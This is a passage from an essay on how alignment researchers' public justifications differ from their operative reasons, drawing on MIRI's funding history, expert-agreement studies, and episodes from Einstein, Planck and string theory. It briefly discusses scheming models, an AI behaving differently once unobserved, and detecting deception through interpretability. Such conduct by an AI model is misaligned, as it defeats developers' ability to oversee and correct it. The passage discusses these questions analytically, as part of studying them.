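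Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything didn't require HRAD to be the best research available. It thought its own assessment might be wrong, particularly since Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. It expected the money to bring more people and more varied ideas into AI safety. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem and the time senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy felt it could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that would best signal its attitude.

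In 2017 Dewey was ambivalent about funding more HRAD research at MIRI. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants at that time to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. HRAD looked weak by this measure because few machine learning researchers were interested in it. But hardly anyone else was likely to fund it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a large difference if the work turned out to matter.

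Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives two main reasons. The first is that an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The second is that Open Philanthropy had by then made several other AI safety grants, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a further grant of about $2.65 million over two years, which a committee handled.

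One new review was therefore a major reason Open Philanthropy raised MIRI's annual grant to two and a half times its previous size. Before this review, Open Philanthropy had looked for a well-qualified enthusiast and had not found one. It was betting that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable, and one good judge's opinion can reasonably change a bet like that.

Open Philanthropy thus had quite different reasons for funding the work than MIRI had for doing it. It could keep funding MIRI even if much of MIRI's case were refuted, and it could stop if other groups became better at training researchers. Outsiders could also wrongly take support for MIRI as agreement with its arguments. *MIRI update and fundraising case*, an appeal to individual donors, listed Dewey and Nick Beckstead, the main investigator of the 2016 grant, among people whose evaluations had endorsed MIRI as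 a good place to give. A donor who read only the names would not have learned what either of them thought of HRAD.

A funder's choice of advisers can also bias its decisions. A commenter on Dewey's assessment noted that all four technical advisers either came from machine learning or favoured it as an approach to alignment, and that two of them worked for OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy also funded. The commenter found no sign that the funder had consulted similarly sceptical advisers about the OpenAI grant. Another person replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and probably knew it better than anyone outside MIRI.

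### Writing for the people who pay

MIRI argued openly with its funder about why its work mattered. Many applicants find it easier to write what they think the funder wants.

*Impact sensationalism* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) reports what academics in the UK and Australia said about the predictions they had to make in grant applications of how their research would benefit people outside universities. The full study, *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2017), covers 50 academics. One British professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Another did not believe in such predictions but thought they would help get funding. An Australian lecturer said that applicants who told a good story about the bigger picture were being imaginative rather than dishonest.

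These interviews show that some academics embellish, but not how many do. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, responded that a small number of proposals went too far and that expert reviewers could tell which claims were plausible. The British research councils said they put the excellence of the research first, and they let applicants who saw no route to outside benefits explain why. The academics whom Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed disagreed about whether the predictions affected funding decisions, so some of them may have embellished without improving their chances of funding.

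Funders usually award alignment grants mainly for the expected benefit, so a researcher who admitted that she just liked the mathematics would probably struggle to get one. But alignment researchers may be more likely than researchers in other fields to sincerely care about the benefit, so they may need to exaggerate it less.

*A Call for AI Safety Research*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told applicants new to the field to begin with the funder's motivations for choosing its research areas. The version published under the new name repeats this advice and suggests that people drafting an application consult a section on "threat models that your research might address", meaning the ways the funder thinks AI might cause harm. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, applicants first send 300 words and hear back within two weeks. Those invited then write a full proposal,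 and the funder decides about two months later.

The funder is right to publish its reasons, because applicants would otherwise have to guess them. But an applicant can also find the threat model closest to the project she already wanted to do and present it as her motive. The funder then learns little about what would make her stop the project. Three hundred words is barely enough for one argument, let alone two. How often applicants choose their stated motives this way is unknown, because nobody seems to have interviewed applicants for alignment grants as Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed academics.

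### How often experts agree

A funder can ask experts to compare proposals instead of relying on applicants' claims about the importance of their work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often AI safety researchers agree in such comparisons.

Baig and colleagues had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for empirical safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, whom she had not talked to about that question.

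| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the researchers' initial agreement of 53% was only slightly above chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, but this combines the effect of discussion with the effect of excluding everyone who wasn't strongly confident. Across all the researchers, discussion did not raise agreement. It may have helped them notice which of their opinions other people would share, though the 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons.

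For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with her 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best AI model they tested, agreed 60% of the time. A funder choosing between two good applications should expect less than 77% agreement, because the test deliberately excluded close calls.

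Low agreement also occurs outside safety research. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared each of 60 proposals written by a trained model with one taken from a published paper. All three agreed in only 5–12% of cases, depending on the quality they were judging. Had they chosen at random between the two proposals and a tie, they would have agreed about 11% of the time. They agreed in 27–32% of cases when comparing the trained model's proposals with those from a model that had only been prompted, so they could recognise larger differences in quality.

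In *TASTE*, experts disagreed about safety proposals that had no human author with a private reason to leave out. The study therefore does not support the idea that such disagreement arises because researchers omit their real reasons. From the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues found that the experts differed over how well particular techniques would work, and that sometimes one of them had misread the text. An experiment on missing reasons would have to show experts the same human proposals with and without the argument that the author relies on.

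### From a first course to a first project

Newcomers often hear the public argument from someone whose own work they can't see. While MIRI was keeping most of its results private, Buck Shlegeris taught classes and led discussions on AI risk at workshops for technical people. Shlegeris wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that he also did most of the technical interviews for MIRI's engineering jobs, and that most of his technical work was on the undisclosed projects. Someone who joined after one of his workshops would have had to take a lot on trust.

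He also managed a scheme that paid people to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into AI safety. This training is useful for many agendas, but it makes some much easier to enter than others. A person who has spent three months on neural networks can start a small interpretability project almost at once, but would need a different education to work on logical uncertainty. Newcomers may therefore narrow their options before they compare the arguments for different agendas. This could partly explain why nearly all the final projects at the training programme Segerie described were on interpretability.

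The next step is often a fellowship. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 of the roughly 600 summer 2026 applicants who reached the third stage for empirical research took a test in which they evaluated an invented research direction. The test is a reasonable way to look for judgement, but an applicant can do well on it without examining her reasons for choosing a field.

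Some MATS fellows learn to write a funder's justifications for research by working with the funder. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which fellows write about the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects and encourage researchers to take them up. They may also draft part of a future call for proposals, with guidance from a mentor and advice from outside experts. A newcomer could therefore help write the reasons that later newcomers adapt their applications to.

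Newcomers can also start with a good reason for doing alignment research but choose a project that doesn't serve it. In 2026 one critic called this the projection problem. People learn that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, conclude that alignment is the most important problem to work on, and decide to align today's models as practice for later ones. Each step sounds sensible, but they may end up doing the testing and monitoring that any company needs before it can sell a model. The critic compared them to charitably funded researchers who set out to prevent a future disaster with self-driving cars and instead help companies sell today's cars sooner. The critic also thought experimenters were too quick to see hidden goals in a model that had merely followed a badly designed scenario.

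The first complaint is stronger when nobody can say what people are supposed to learn from the project about later systems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to address this by tying each practical task to a longer-term goal. Companies may do less safety work than everyone else would like, even when some of it is profitable. But the incentives favour the drift, given that Kulveit's group got almost no credit for not pursuing commercially useful ideas.

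The critic advised people entering the field to keep asking whether they are working on the problem they think they are. A fellow on a four-month project may struggle to answer, because her mentor chose the problem and may have had reasons they never discussed.

### Borrowing other people's judgement

Nobody can investigate every agenda for 100 hours, so newcomers and funders both defer to people who seem to know more. Dewey did so openly. He thought MIRI's staff were thoughtful and had a good record on AI risk, so he considered it a mistake to assign only a 1% chance to their views being closer to the truth than his.

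Dewey also considered how closely people had examined the work, not just how many supported it. Few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, but he believed it was a significant advance, mainly because that was the view of the handful he knew had evaluated it seriously. He gave more weight to the lack of support for HRAD because his advisers had looked at that work closely and were still unconvinced. A machine learning researcher objected in the comments that most people in AI had never heard of HRAD's problems, so their silence meant very little.

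Deference can also make support look broader than it is. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 20% chance that an agenda is worth joining, which is odds of 1 to 4. Five people recommend it, and each is twice as likely to recommend an agenda that is worth joining as one that isn't. If they all reached their opinions independently, the odds rise to 32 to 4, or about 89%. If four of them copied the first, the newcomer still hears five recommendations, but together they are only as informative as one, so the odds rise to 2 to 4, or about 33%.

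She could ask each of them why, but the answers can mislead her if all five have learned to give the public argument. They may sound as though they copied each other even though each has a different private reason, or they may all have heard the argument in the same introductory course. She would learn more by asking what would make them leave.

### What simple arguments are good for

Researchers can still give newcomers a simple argument first and the full justification later. The simple version gets people to look at a problem, and some of them will stay long enough to criticise the argument or improve on it, as Segerie did with interpretability.

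Simple, shared arguments also help strangers coordinate. When a funder publishes a short account of the dangers it worries about, researchers can see which parts of the problem have attracted money and which might need more people, even if they privately rank the dangers differently.

Assessing agendas in depth is also slow. Someone who spent 100 hours on each could assess about 20 in a working year of 2,000 hours. Dewey spent most of his effort on drafts he didn't use, and the four-step argument he kept was one that MIRI recognised as its own. A simple argument can be the best one available to an outsider, at least for now.

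How much someone loses by being wrong depends on how much they have committed. Open Philanthropy began with a single grant of $500,000 and planned a more thorough review in two years. A four-month fellowship is similarly easy to abandon, and the invented researcher's student would lose little if he learned her real reason in the first month. By the fourth year of a doctorate, he would already have turned down other projects because of an argument she had never relied on.

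## Similar gaps in the history of science

Physics students also learn reasons that the original researchers did not rely on. Many textbooks explain why Einstein proposed special relativity and Planck proposed the quantum, but historians who read the papers and letters found that much of the explanation was wrong. This does physics students little harm, because a century of experiments now supports both theories. A student who chose an alignment agenda for the wrong reason has no comparable evidence to support that choice.

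### Einstein and the Michelson–Morley experiment

Most nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in an invisible medium called the ether. If so, the Earth should be moving through it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion by splitting a beam of light, sending the halves along two arms at right angles, and bringing them back together. If v is the Earth's speed through the ether, c is the speed of light and each arm has length L, the round trips should take:

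- (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) along the direction of motion
- (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) across it

The Earth orbits the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the two times should differ by about one part in 200 million. Michelson and Morley could have measured a difference that small, but they did not find it.

In the usual story, Einstein accepted the Michelson-Morley result and worked out its consequences. Robert Millikan, once a junior colleague of Michelson's in Chicago, called special relativity a "generalization from Michelson's experiment", as van Dongen (2009) recounts in *On the role of the Michelson-Morley experiment*.

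But Einstein's 1905 paper never names the experiment. It begins with a magnet and a coil of wire. Moving either one towards the other produces the same current, yet physicists explained the current differently depending on which one moved. Einstein thought that only their relative motion should matter. He then mentioned failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion, without saying which ones.

In 1969 the historian Gerald Holton compared the textbook story with the documents then available and found little evidence that Michelson's experiment had been crucial to Einstein's thinking. The Einstein Papers Project's *Einstein's Lecture at Kyoto University* describes that evidence as at best indirect. In a 1954 letter, Einstein wrote that the experiment had played "no role or at least no decisive role" in his personal struggle, and that he could not remember whether he had known of it in 1905.

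Later evidence complicates what looks like a case of substitution. In 1899 Einstein wrote to his fiancée, Mileva Marić, that he had read a review by the physicist Wilhelm Wien, which described 13 experiments on motion through the ether, including Michelson and Morley's. Van Dongen also discusses notes from a short talk at a Chicago school in 1921, in which Einstein recalled wondering whether he could detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and then learning as a student that Michelson and others had already tried. He said something similar in Kyoto the next year, but the surviving notes are in Japanese, and translators disagree about whether he said that he had known the result or only what he would have concluded if he had known it.

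Van Dongen gives more weight to the 1921 account because it fits the letters, although Einstein may have wanted to please Michelson's home audience. By the time Einstein denied the experiment's influence, he had come to believe that physicists find fundamental theories mainly through mathematical creativity, and van Dongen thinks this belief affected his memories. Soares's recollection of why MIRI wrote so much about recursive self-improvement had a similar weakness, and documents from the time were again better evidence.

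Weinstein (2025), in *From Drag to Invariance*, gives experiments a larger part. She argues that a group of awkward results influenced Einstein between 1895 and 1905. In one, the French physicist Hippolyte Fizeau had sent light through moving water and found that the water carried the light along at only about 44% of the water's speed. Einstein was inclined for a time towards an emission theory, in which the speed of light depends on the speed of its source. In Weinstein's reconstruction, Fizeau's result ruled out that theory. If she is right, textbooks are correct that experiments guided Einstein, but they simplify the history by picking out one.

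Holton thought textbook authors had understandable reasons for presenting relativity as the result of a single striking experiment. Students accept the theory more easily when an experiment seems to require it. The story also suited empiricist philosophers, who wanted an example of a great theory built directly on observation. Its main harm was therefore to give a misleading lesson about how physicists find theories.

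Holton concluded that discoveries like Einstein's depend on private insights that nobody can fully specify. The philosophical paper *Einstein's Discovery of Special Relativity* accepts his history but not this conclusion, because Einstein's main reasons could have been non-empirical and still open to public discussion. The example of the magnet and the coil supports this reply. Unlike Collins's laser builders, who could not write down everything they knew, Einstein put his complaint on the first page of his paper, where anyone could assess it.

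Einstein's reasons made a practical difference in 1906, when Walter Kaufmann announced that his measurements of fast electrons contradicted relativity. Einstein admitted that two rival theories fitted the data better, but he thought both improbable, partly because they covered a narrower range of phenomena. Physicists took about ten years to establish that Kaufmann's equipment had been inadequate. Someone who believed that relativity rested on a single experiment would have had good reason to abandon it when Kaufmann's experiment contradicted it.

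### Planck and the ultraviolet catastrophe

In the 1890s, physicists wanted a formula for the energy of a hot object's glow at each frequency. The historian Helge Kragh, in Physics World's *Max Planck* (2000), calls the story students usually hear about this work "closer to a fairytale than to historical truth". In that story, classical physics gave the absurd answer that the energy rises without limit towards the ultraviolet, and Max Planck then solved the problem by proposing that energy comes in packets, or quanta.

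The dates alone make the story doubtful. Lord Rayleigh noticed the problem in June 1900, a few months before Planck's breakthrough, but the textbook formula dates from 1905. It is u = 8πf²kT/c³, where u is the energy density at frequency f, T is the temperature, and k is a constant. Paul Ehrenfest coined the name "ultraviolet catastrophe" in 1911. Planck ignored Rayleigh's argument because he did not accept the theorem behind it, which gives every oscillator the same average energy.

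Planck's real interest was the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Ludwig Boltzmann held that this was only a matter of probability. Planck thought the law was absolute and hoped to derive it from more basic physics. Klein, in *Thermodynamics and Quanta in Planck's Work*, also traces the quantum to Planck's search for a deeper understanding of this law. In 1899 Planck believed he had made good progress, because his expression for entropy led to a formula that Wien had proposed three years earlier and that fitted the measurements well:

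u = af³ / e^(bf/T)

Experimenters in Berlin then found that Wien's formula failed at very low frequencies, which is the opposite end of the spectrum from the ultraviolet. Planck revised his expression for entropy and in October 1900 presented a new formula:

u = af³ / (e^(bf/T) − 1)

Subtracting 1 makes almost no difference at high frequencies. When bf/T is 5, Planck's formula gives 0.7% more energy than Wien's. When bf/T is 0.1, it gives more than ten times as much, as the new measurements required.

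The formula worked, but Planck had no satisfactory derivation of it. He turned reluctantly to Boltzmann's method, in which the entropy is S = k log W and W is the number of ways to share the energy among the oscillators. If energy can be divided without limit, there are infinitely many ways. Planck divided it into equal portions of size hf, where h is a constant, so that he could count the ways. For example, two oscillators can share three portions in four ways, since the first can have none, one, two or all three. In 1931 he described the portions as "a purely formal assumption" to which he had not given much thought.

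Thomas Kuhn doubted that Planck had introduced the quantum in 1900. Planck's papers of 1900 and 1901 nowhere clearly state that the energy of a single oscillator must be a whole multiple of hf. His 1906 lectures treated that energy as continuous, and he did not accept the break with classical physics until about 1908. Historians still dispute this reading. Kragh finds evidence on both sides, but thinks there is a strong case that Einstein was the first to recognise what Planck's theory implied.

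Physicists quickly adopted Planck's formula because it was accurate, but very few took any interest in how he had justified it. For several years nobody thought it threatened classical physics. In 1908 the Nobel committee recommended Planck for the physics prize. According to Times Higher Education, a major reason was that his formula gave a value for the charge of the electron that agreed with Ernest Rutherford's measurement. The Swedish academy refused him the prize after learning that the portions of energy in his derivation were unorthodox. It later gave him the 1918 prize for discovering these portions, known as energy quanta.

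This gap between what physicists valued in Planck's work and what the work depended on probably delayed recognition of the quantum. The story that Planck was responding to the ultraviolet catastrophe came later and did less harm, though it has lasted. *The Ultraviolet myth* (Bomark and Renstrøm, 2024) counts it among the most common myths in the history of quantum physics and argues that teachers should stop copying it uncritically. It is a clear case of substitution, but by later writers, since Planck never gave the catastrophe as his reason.

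### How textbooks and papers tidy the record

Kuhn gave a general explanation for such stories in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He pointed out that science textbooks are meant to teach the problems, data and theories that scientists currently accept, so authors have to rewrite them after a revolution in the field. They keep the parts of earlier work that look like contributions to today's problems, and readers come to think that earlier scientists were working on those problems all along.

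One of Kuhn's examples is Robert Boyle, whom chemistry textbooks credit with the definition of an element. Boyle said he was only paraphrasing a traditional idea, and he paraphrased it to argue that there are no elements. Similarly, Newton credited Galileo with discovering how bodies move under the constant force of gravity, though Galileo's discussion of falling bodies hardly mentions forces.

Scientists also rewrite their own histories. The chemist John Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at his atomic theory. All three make him seem interested from early on in the proportions in which substances combine. Kuhn argued that Dalton thought of this problem only when he found its solution, near the end of his creative work. He had started with questions from physics and meteorology.

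Kuhn considered presenting science one result at a time perfectly good pedagogy, but he objected that students never learn how much the questions have changed. Alignment researchers have changed their questions too, as when Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks. But they have no agreed body of results to put in a textbook, so a newcomer who doesn't learn the history may also not realize that researchers still disagree about which questions to ask.

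Textbooks usually describe other people's work, often decades later, whereas scientists write papers about their own research soon after doing it. Even so, in a BBC talk titled *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) said that it is, because it misrepresents the thinking behind the work. He was not accusing anyone of faking data. A typical biology paper presents methods, then results, and leaves interpretation to the discussion section, as if the scientists had gathered the facts before having any ideas. Medawar held that scientists begin with a guess, which determines the experiments they do and the observations they consider relevant. He wanted them to put the discussion first.

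Medawar admitted that he was exaggerating, and he presented his view as a hypothesis for later speakers to test. His view also needs some adjustment to apply to alignment. His biologists hide that they had any expectation, whereas the invented interpretability researcher announces a purpose at the start of her talk, but it isn't the one that guides her choice of experiments. Moving the discussion to the front would not help her audience, because she could put the argument about catching lies there too.

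### String theory and the reasons for trusting it

According to string theory, elementary particles are tiny vibrating strings. Its supporters present it to the public as a possible theory of everything that would describe gravity and quantum physics together. This explains why the theory would matter if it were true, but it isn't a reason to believe it. Many physicists trust the theory even though they have worked on it for decades without being able to test it directly.

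The philosopher Richard Dawid tried to explain this trust in his book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). A review from APS, the American Physical Society, sets out his three arguments:

1. No alternatives: string theory is the only available option for a unified theory of gravity and the other forces.
2. Unexpected explanatory coherence: it has turned out to connect ideas that seemed unrelated.
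3. Meta-induction: earlier theories from the same tradition of research went on to succeed, so this one probably will too.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of string theory, reviewed the book under the same title, *String Theory and the Scientific Method*. He calls the first argument the best of the three, but objects that it is normal in science for an unsuccessful idea to have no good alternatives until somebody thinks of a better one.

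A simple calculation shows how much the argument can raise confidence in a theory. Suppose string theory has a 50% chance of being right if very few theories could fit the known facts, and a 1% chance if many could. If a physicist thinks there is a 10% chance that very few could fit, her confidence in string theory is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 5.9%. Her colleagues then search for alternatives and find none. Suppose this result has a 90% probability if few theories could fit. How much it should raise her confidence depends on how probable it would be if many could.

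| Chance of finding no alternative if many exist | Her confidence in string theory after the search |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 13.3% |
| 80%, because the problem is so hard | 6.4% |

The search supports string theory in both cases, but only negligibly in the second. The philosopher Tushar Menon makes essentially this objection to Dawid's whole project. Dawid has to show that support without experiments can be more than negligible, and Menon argues that he doesn't.

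The second argument relies on surprises, such as the discovery that a theory first meant to describe the strong nuclear force also seemed to contain gravity. Woit complains that Dawid uncritically repeats string theorists' claims about such surprises. He thinks one could equally well argue that string theory has become more dubious as people have understood it better. His example is the "landscape", the enormous number of possible universes that the theory appears to allow, which makes it hard to get a definite prediction about ours.

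For the third argument, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of electroweak theory, which unites electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force. Experiments at CERN confirmed it in the 1970s and 1980s. But the argument depends on which past theories one counts. Physicists remember the ones that succeeded, and those faced experimental tests much sooner than string theory has.

Dawid replied that such critics misunderstand him. In a passage that Woit quotes in *String Theory and Post-Empiricism*, he says that the arguments do rest on observations of how research has gone. Nobody has found a good alternative, and theories without alternatives have tended to prove viable. This is a fair defence against the charge of ignoring evidence, but it also means that the first argument depends on the third for much of its strength, so they are not independent. In *String theory can survive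 even without empirical evidence*, a later article for general readers, Dawid still maintains that a theory can become probably viable without a test.

Cabrera, a philosopher at Kansas State University, keeps much of what Dawid noticed by distinguishing reasons to accept a theory from reasons to pursue it. He thinks Dawid's arguments work better as reasons to pursue. A physicist who is only 6.4% confident in string theory should not believe it, but she could sensibly spend her career on it if it is the only candidate and would be enormously important if true. An operative justification for a research agenda is also a reason to pursue it.

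String theory is therefore the closest of these cases to alignment. Dawid wrote down the reasons for trusting the work while its main claim was still untested, and critics could then answer them one at a time, as Segerie did with Nanda's list of arguments for interpretability. The dispute continued, but it was clearer what people disagreed about. Dawid was reconstructing other people's reasons, as Rice and Manheim did for MIRI. Whether his three arguments are operative depends on whether string theorists would change course without them, and a philosopher's reconstruction can't establish that.

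People in alignment already use arguments of the same types. The claim that nobody could align advanced AI without highly reliable agent design is an argument from no alternatives. Wentworth's search for True Names led back to problems on MIRI's list. This is some evidence of coherence, but weaker evidence when the researchers have read each other's work. Altair cited the record of earlier theories in support of agent foundations, while Dewey cited it as a reason for doubt.

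### How far the comparison holds

Experiments eventually made Einstein's and Planck's original motives unimportant. Millikan, for example, spent ten years testing the equation Einstein proposed in 1905 for how light knocks electrons out of metal. He thought the reasoning behind it was unreasonable and expected the equation to fail, but by 1915 he had to report that it was correct. Reichenbach's separation of discovery from justification fits this case well, because Millikan could check the equation without settling how Einstein had come to believe it.

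In alignment, it isn't always possible to wait for evidence to settle a claim. Yudkowsky fears a first failure that nobody survives, which would confirm his view too late to be of use. Developers will also have to decide whether to release a model that might be scheming before they have seen what it does with a real opportunity. Physicists could wait because Kaufmann's faulty measurements, though they misled the field for a decade, put no one in danger.

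Another difference between the two fields is that a newcomer to alignment uses the taught argument to decide what to work on. A physics student who believes the story about the ultraviolet catastrophe will still calculate the right spectrum, and her mistake affects no decision she has to make.

The choice of cases is also misleading. Einstein and Planck are famous because they were right, and textbooks leave out the many physicists whose private reasons led nowhere. Their success therefore can't show that relying on private reasons is safe, only, at most, that a gap between private and public reasons does not prevent good work.

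Still, alignment researchers can test more than this contrast suggests. Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's search for a planted fault produced results on existing models, and Christiano learned within a few years that he had misjudged the model size that debate would need. Even the dispute over scheming was partly about how neural networks generalise, which researchers can study in existing networks.

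Each of these tests leaves open whether its result will hold for more capable models. Researchers can partly check this by writing down what they expect a method to do on the next generation of models, then testing it a year or so later. A series of successes would give them something like the track record that Dawid claims for particle physics, with the advantage that they had made their predictions in advance. That record would be weakest as evidence about the case that worries people most, an AI that behaves differently once nobody can stop it, because no earlier model would have been in that position.

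Physicists had a similar problem with less at stake. Nobody has to rely on string theory to build anything, so physicists can pursue it for another fifty years based on Dawid's arguments without accepting it. AI developers may not be able to separate pursuit from acceptance for that long. A modest chance that interpretability will one day expose deception is enough to justify starting a doctorate on it, but not releasing a powerful model because an interpretability audit found nothing wrong.

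## Attempts to make researchers state what they rely on

Alignment researchers can write down their reasons while the work is still going on, whereas historians had to work out Einstein's from letters and lecture notes long after he had acted on them. In 2019, Adamczewski asked people to say which arguments motivated them, and since then researchers have tried or proposed four main ways of recording such reasons.

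| Remedy | What goes on paper | Who can check it | Form of gap it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published cruxes | A researcher names the beliefs she would change course over, and announces when they change | Anyone who compares the statement with what she does later | Substitution and, over time, rationalisation |
| Dated plans | A researcher sets out her steps and expectations, and revises them in public | Anyone who compares the versions | Simplification and rationalisation |
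| Training stories | A team describes the model its training should produce, and why it expects that result | People who understand the training method | Simplification |
| Shallow reviews | Outsiders summarise each agenda's theory of change and list its critics | The researchers they describe | Plurality, where one slogan covers several agendas |

### Published cruxes

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes that people who make complicated decisions about AI should publish their cruxes, then either admit it when events prove those cruxes wrong or say clearly that their cruxes have changed. He wants individuals to do this in their own names because no one person has to answer for a group's statement.

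Ngo's main example is Amodei. He argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance AI capabilities, the company's staff and other alignment researchers could have responded properly when it began advancing them. Ngo finds it telling that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the change. But perhaps few of them had ever treated restraint as a crux, and outsiders can't tell without published statements.

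Observers can sometimes notice a gap between a person's public argument and later actions even if that person promised nothing. Ngo remembers Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by reducing an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of computing power. Ngo concluded that Altman had misrepresented his motives. Altman could also have changed his mind, and the second half of Ngo's proposal would have required him to say so.

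Ngo also states his own crux, which is that research is robustly valuable insofar as it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have high integrity. He expects readers to trust him more if they see him keep to this standard, or explain why he dropped it. This is more than most people have offered, but it would be hard to show that he had broken the standard, because it has no date and two readers could easily disagree about whether a project is deep or a researcher has integrity.

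Researchers are less willing to admit a change in what they rely on than to state it in the first place. Ngo found Christiano's retrospective on RLHF defensive but gives him some credit for it, and complains that Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and most other influential people have written nothing similar. When Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its change of direction, one reader thanked him, saying that most people "pivot quietly".

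### Plans with dates

Wentworth published a plan for solving alignment in 2021 and has revised it around the end of most years since. The first version, *The Plan*, had two main steps: clear up the basic confusions about agency, then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this a better than 50% chance of working in time, and his median estimate of the time available was 10 to 15 years.

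Wentworth later changed the second step. A commenter on the next update, *The Plan* (2022), explained that he had aimed at human values because he considered them strictly harder than corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, so a solution for human values would also solve corrigibility. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he instead hoped to understand abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable. He would then look inside an AI for a concept that would make a good goal and redirect the AI's own problem-solving towards it.

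Wentworth says he isn't really trying to make one particular plan happen. He considers many possible plans and works on the problem that would block most of them, which he believes is natural abstraction. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) explains the idea with a box of gas. Collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time an observer can predict the gas only from its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. This would be equally true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. If many concepts are natural in this sense, an AI should use the same ones people do, and researchers could look for them inside it.

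A critic can therefore see which premises to attack. Showing that nobody can redirect an AI's problem-solving would refute one plan, but Wentworth would probably keep working on abstraction unless the critic also showed that other promising plans don't need it. Critics can also challenge smaller premises. Wentworth wants to know why nearly all technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency graphs, have the same basic form, since this may be a clue about natural abstractions. One reader suggested that people can't follow many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because it would need too many arrows. If that is right, the diagrams' common form is better evidence about human minds than about the world.

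The old versions also make it harder for Wentworth to forget what he used to expect. By the end of 2024 he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, because he had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on a paradigm and speed up. He and his colleague David Lorell had spent three or four months trying to build an image editor from their theory. The editor worked badly and the project taught them little, and he called it a fairly major mistake.

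In the 2025 update, Wentworth says he and Lorell are looking for the theory's next "foothold" but cannot yet describe it. The update gives no new probability of success, and one reader asked how his estimate of the time left had changed. Another thought he had made less progress than his 2024 statement about how close he was had suggested, though this reader had not followed the research in detail since that summer. Readers can see from the series how his views have changed, but the update lists many open problems and no result that would make him give up on natural abstraction, so they cannot predict when he would stop.

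Dates help only if other people can tell whether the researcher met them. *Research Agenda*, another agent foundations plan, said at the end of 2023 that its author hoped to solve alignment by 2030 and expected "intermediate solid results" by the end of 2025. He later reported that he was pretty satisfied with how this was turning out, but nobody else had a definition of a solid result to check this against. He did offer rewards to anyone who could find flaws in the plan.

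Public accounts also go out of date quickly. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, reports that the agenda of ARC, Christiano's old organisation, changed a good deal in about 15 months. Much of what its researchers now consider central appears in neither of the two previous public accounts. They hope to watch how structure forms in a model during training, and use what they see to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate without first seeing such a failure in a test. A critic relying on the older accounts would have missed most of this. Even the new account is only Winer's view, as he says he doesn't speak for the whole organisation.

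### Training stories

Evan Hubinger proposed a stricter format, the training story, in 2021. Its two main parts are a description of the model that training should produce and the reasons for expecting training to produce that model rather than another.

Suppose a team wants to use RLHF to make a truthful assistant. The team writes that training should produce a model that reports what it believes, because raters reward true answers. Writing down both the prediction and the reason for it makes the weak step easy to see. Raters reward answers that seem true to them, so training might equally produce a model that reports what the raters believe. The team now has to explain why it expects the first model, or test the two possibilities on questions that raters usually get wrong.

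A training story describes a model, not the researcher's reasons for choosing a method, so she can write an excellent one even if she chose the method because it is fashionable. The format also suits some agendas much better than others, since a theorist who studies logical uncertainty may have no training run to describe.

People other than a proposal's inventor can also write its training story, but they then face the same problem that Dewey had with MIRI. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* (2022), from a summer research programme, applies the format to several proposals for safe AI. Its author warns that the researchers behind those proposals had not endorsed the results, and that his or her understanding of the proposals was fairly shallow. Such a story may be clearer than the original proposal and still omit the reason the proposal's inventor relies on.

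### The shallow reviews

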